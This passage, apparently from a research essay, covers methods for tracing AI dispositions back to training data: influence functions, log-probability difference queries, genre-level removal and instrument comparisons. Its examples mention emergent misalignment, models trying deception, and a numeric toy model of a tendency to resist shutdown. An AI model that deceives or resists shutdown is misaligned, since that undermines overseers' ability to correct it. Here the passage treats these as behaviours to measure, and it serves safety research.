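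Reinforcement learning further complicates these estimates because the model generates some of its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes between replaying the recorded data through a slightly altered model and letting the altered model generate new data. The two can give effects of opposite sign. The same problem may arise with pretraining text. If a story makes a base model more likely to try deception, reinforcement learning will penalize deception more often, and the finished assistant could be more honest. A calculation that holds the later data fixed would not capture this effect.

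### Turning a disposition into a query

An influence function needs an output that changes smoothly with the parameters. The share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned answer doesn't, since it jumps whenever one answer overtakes the other. A natural substitute is the average difference in log-probability over K questions:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ [ log p(misaligned answer to k) − log p(aligned answer to k) ]

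The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so even a test with thousands of questions needs only one search through the corpus.

The query subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answer from that of the misaligned answer because a text can raise both. Suppose a text raises the log-probability of the misaligned answer by 0.03 and that of the aligned answer by 0.05, perhaps because both use its vocabulary. A query about the misaligned answer alone would give the text a score of +0.03 and count it as a cause of misalignment. The difference is −0.02, because the text favors the aligned answer.

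This average can still mislead, because it gives a change the same weight whether one answer is much more likely or the two are close. Using the probability of the misaligned answer instead corrects for this. A small change in the difference changes that probability by a quarter as much when the two answers are equally likely, but by less than 1% as much when the aligned answer is about 150 times as likely.

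Such choices can change which texts rank highest. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a convex model of clothing images, for which they could calculate exact effects. The ranking of training images depended on whether they measured the loss on a test image or the model's raw score for the label, and on whether they removed a training image or increased its weight. The ranking from one training step was almost uncorrelated with the one from the standard influence formula, which assumes that the model fully reaches the new minimum of its training loss. Two methods can therefore trace a value to different texts without either being wrong. Li and colleagues also found that, in language models, measures closer to the behaviour of interest could find relevant examples that the usual loss obscured.

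The closest test of influence functions on a disposition studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored the influence of fine-tuning examples and then retrained on selected ones. Training on high-scoring examples produced more misalignment, and training on low-scoring ones produced less. This is good evidence that the scores can predict changes in behaviour across many subjects. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the study couldn't establish what made them influential. Advice that was more wrong and more assertive scored somewhat higher, yet selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence.

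### From single texts to a whole genre

Adding up the influence scores of all science fiction stories about AI and multiplying by −1/N can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing them all, even if every score is exact.

Repetition is one reason. Suppose that a model's tendency to resist shutdown, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on the number n of relevant stories as 1 − e^(−n/100). With 300 stories, the tendency is 0.95. Adding or removing one story changes it by about 0.0005, so the influences of all 300 add up to about 0.15. Removing all 300 would lower the tendency by 0.95, more than six times as much.

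Similar errors occur when different kinds of text can substitute for each other, as in the earlier example where removing either science fiction or forum debates had no effect but removing both did. Adding separate effects can also overstate the total. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a behaviour appears only if the corpus includes at least one of text groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. If the corpus contains only groups 1 and 3, removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so the separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

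The formula also becomes less accurate as the change grows. In the one-parameter example, removing a share p of the texts changes θ by 1/(1 − p) times the predicted amount. The error would be modest for the 9.3% of text that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged. But in neural networks, the error from the straight-line assumption rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once.

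The standard test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score, is unlikely to expose these problems. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the score and corrects it for noise between training runs. The score compares summed influences with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. If a corpus has 10,000 relevant stories, a random half would contain about 5,000 of them, give or take 100, so the test never comes close to removing the genre. A more relevant test would remove whole genres, retrain, and compare the results with the summed influences. Influence scores could help choose which genres to remove first.

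### Influence functions and instruments

An influence function requires the model's parameters and the text of the corpus, so for most commercial models only the developer can use one. An instrument can require much less access. Jia and Nagaraj needed only the models' answers and a list of the books in Books3.

The two methods also estimate different effects. An instrument estimates the average effect of the texts whose exposure it changed. An influence function estimates each text's effect on one trained model separately, but only for a slight change in the text's weight in the training loss. If a second copy of a text has much less effect than the first, neither method shows how the model would differ if it had been trained without that text.

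For research on values, the most important advantage of influence functions is that they can include effects on a general disposition, which cancel out when an instrument compares topics within one model. An influence function has no comparison group, so it can attribute some of a model's honesty about medicine to a text about accounting. However, a general disposition probably depends on millions of texts, and adding up the influences of single texts is least reliable when there are that many.

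Confounding is less of a problem for influence functions, because they estimate a text's effect from its own gradient instead of comparing it with other texts. But it is still a problem when a researcher interprets the results. If the most influential texts are science fiction about AI, their influence may come from their subject, dialogue, first-person narrators or emotional tone. To separate these, a researcher would need versions of the stories edited to change one feature at a time.

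Influence functions and instruments have largely unrelated sources of error, so one method could check the other. Influence functions err mainly through their approximations, while instruments err when they are weak or violate exclusion. For example, a deduplication program's random seed can determine which near-copies it keeps and which it deletes. A developer could use influence scores to predict how each deletion changed the model's stance on that text's topic, then compare the predictions with the actual differences between topics. If the predictions were right on average, a one-point difference in predicted stance would go with a one-point difference in actual stance. No known study has tried this comparison, which would test influence functions against real changes in pretraining data without retraining, although only for effects specific to a topic.
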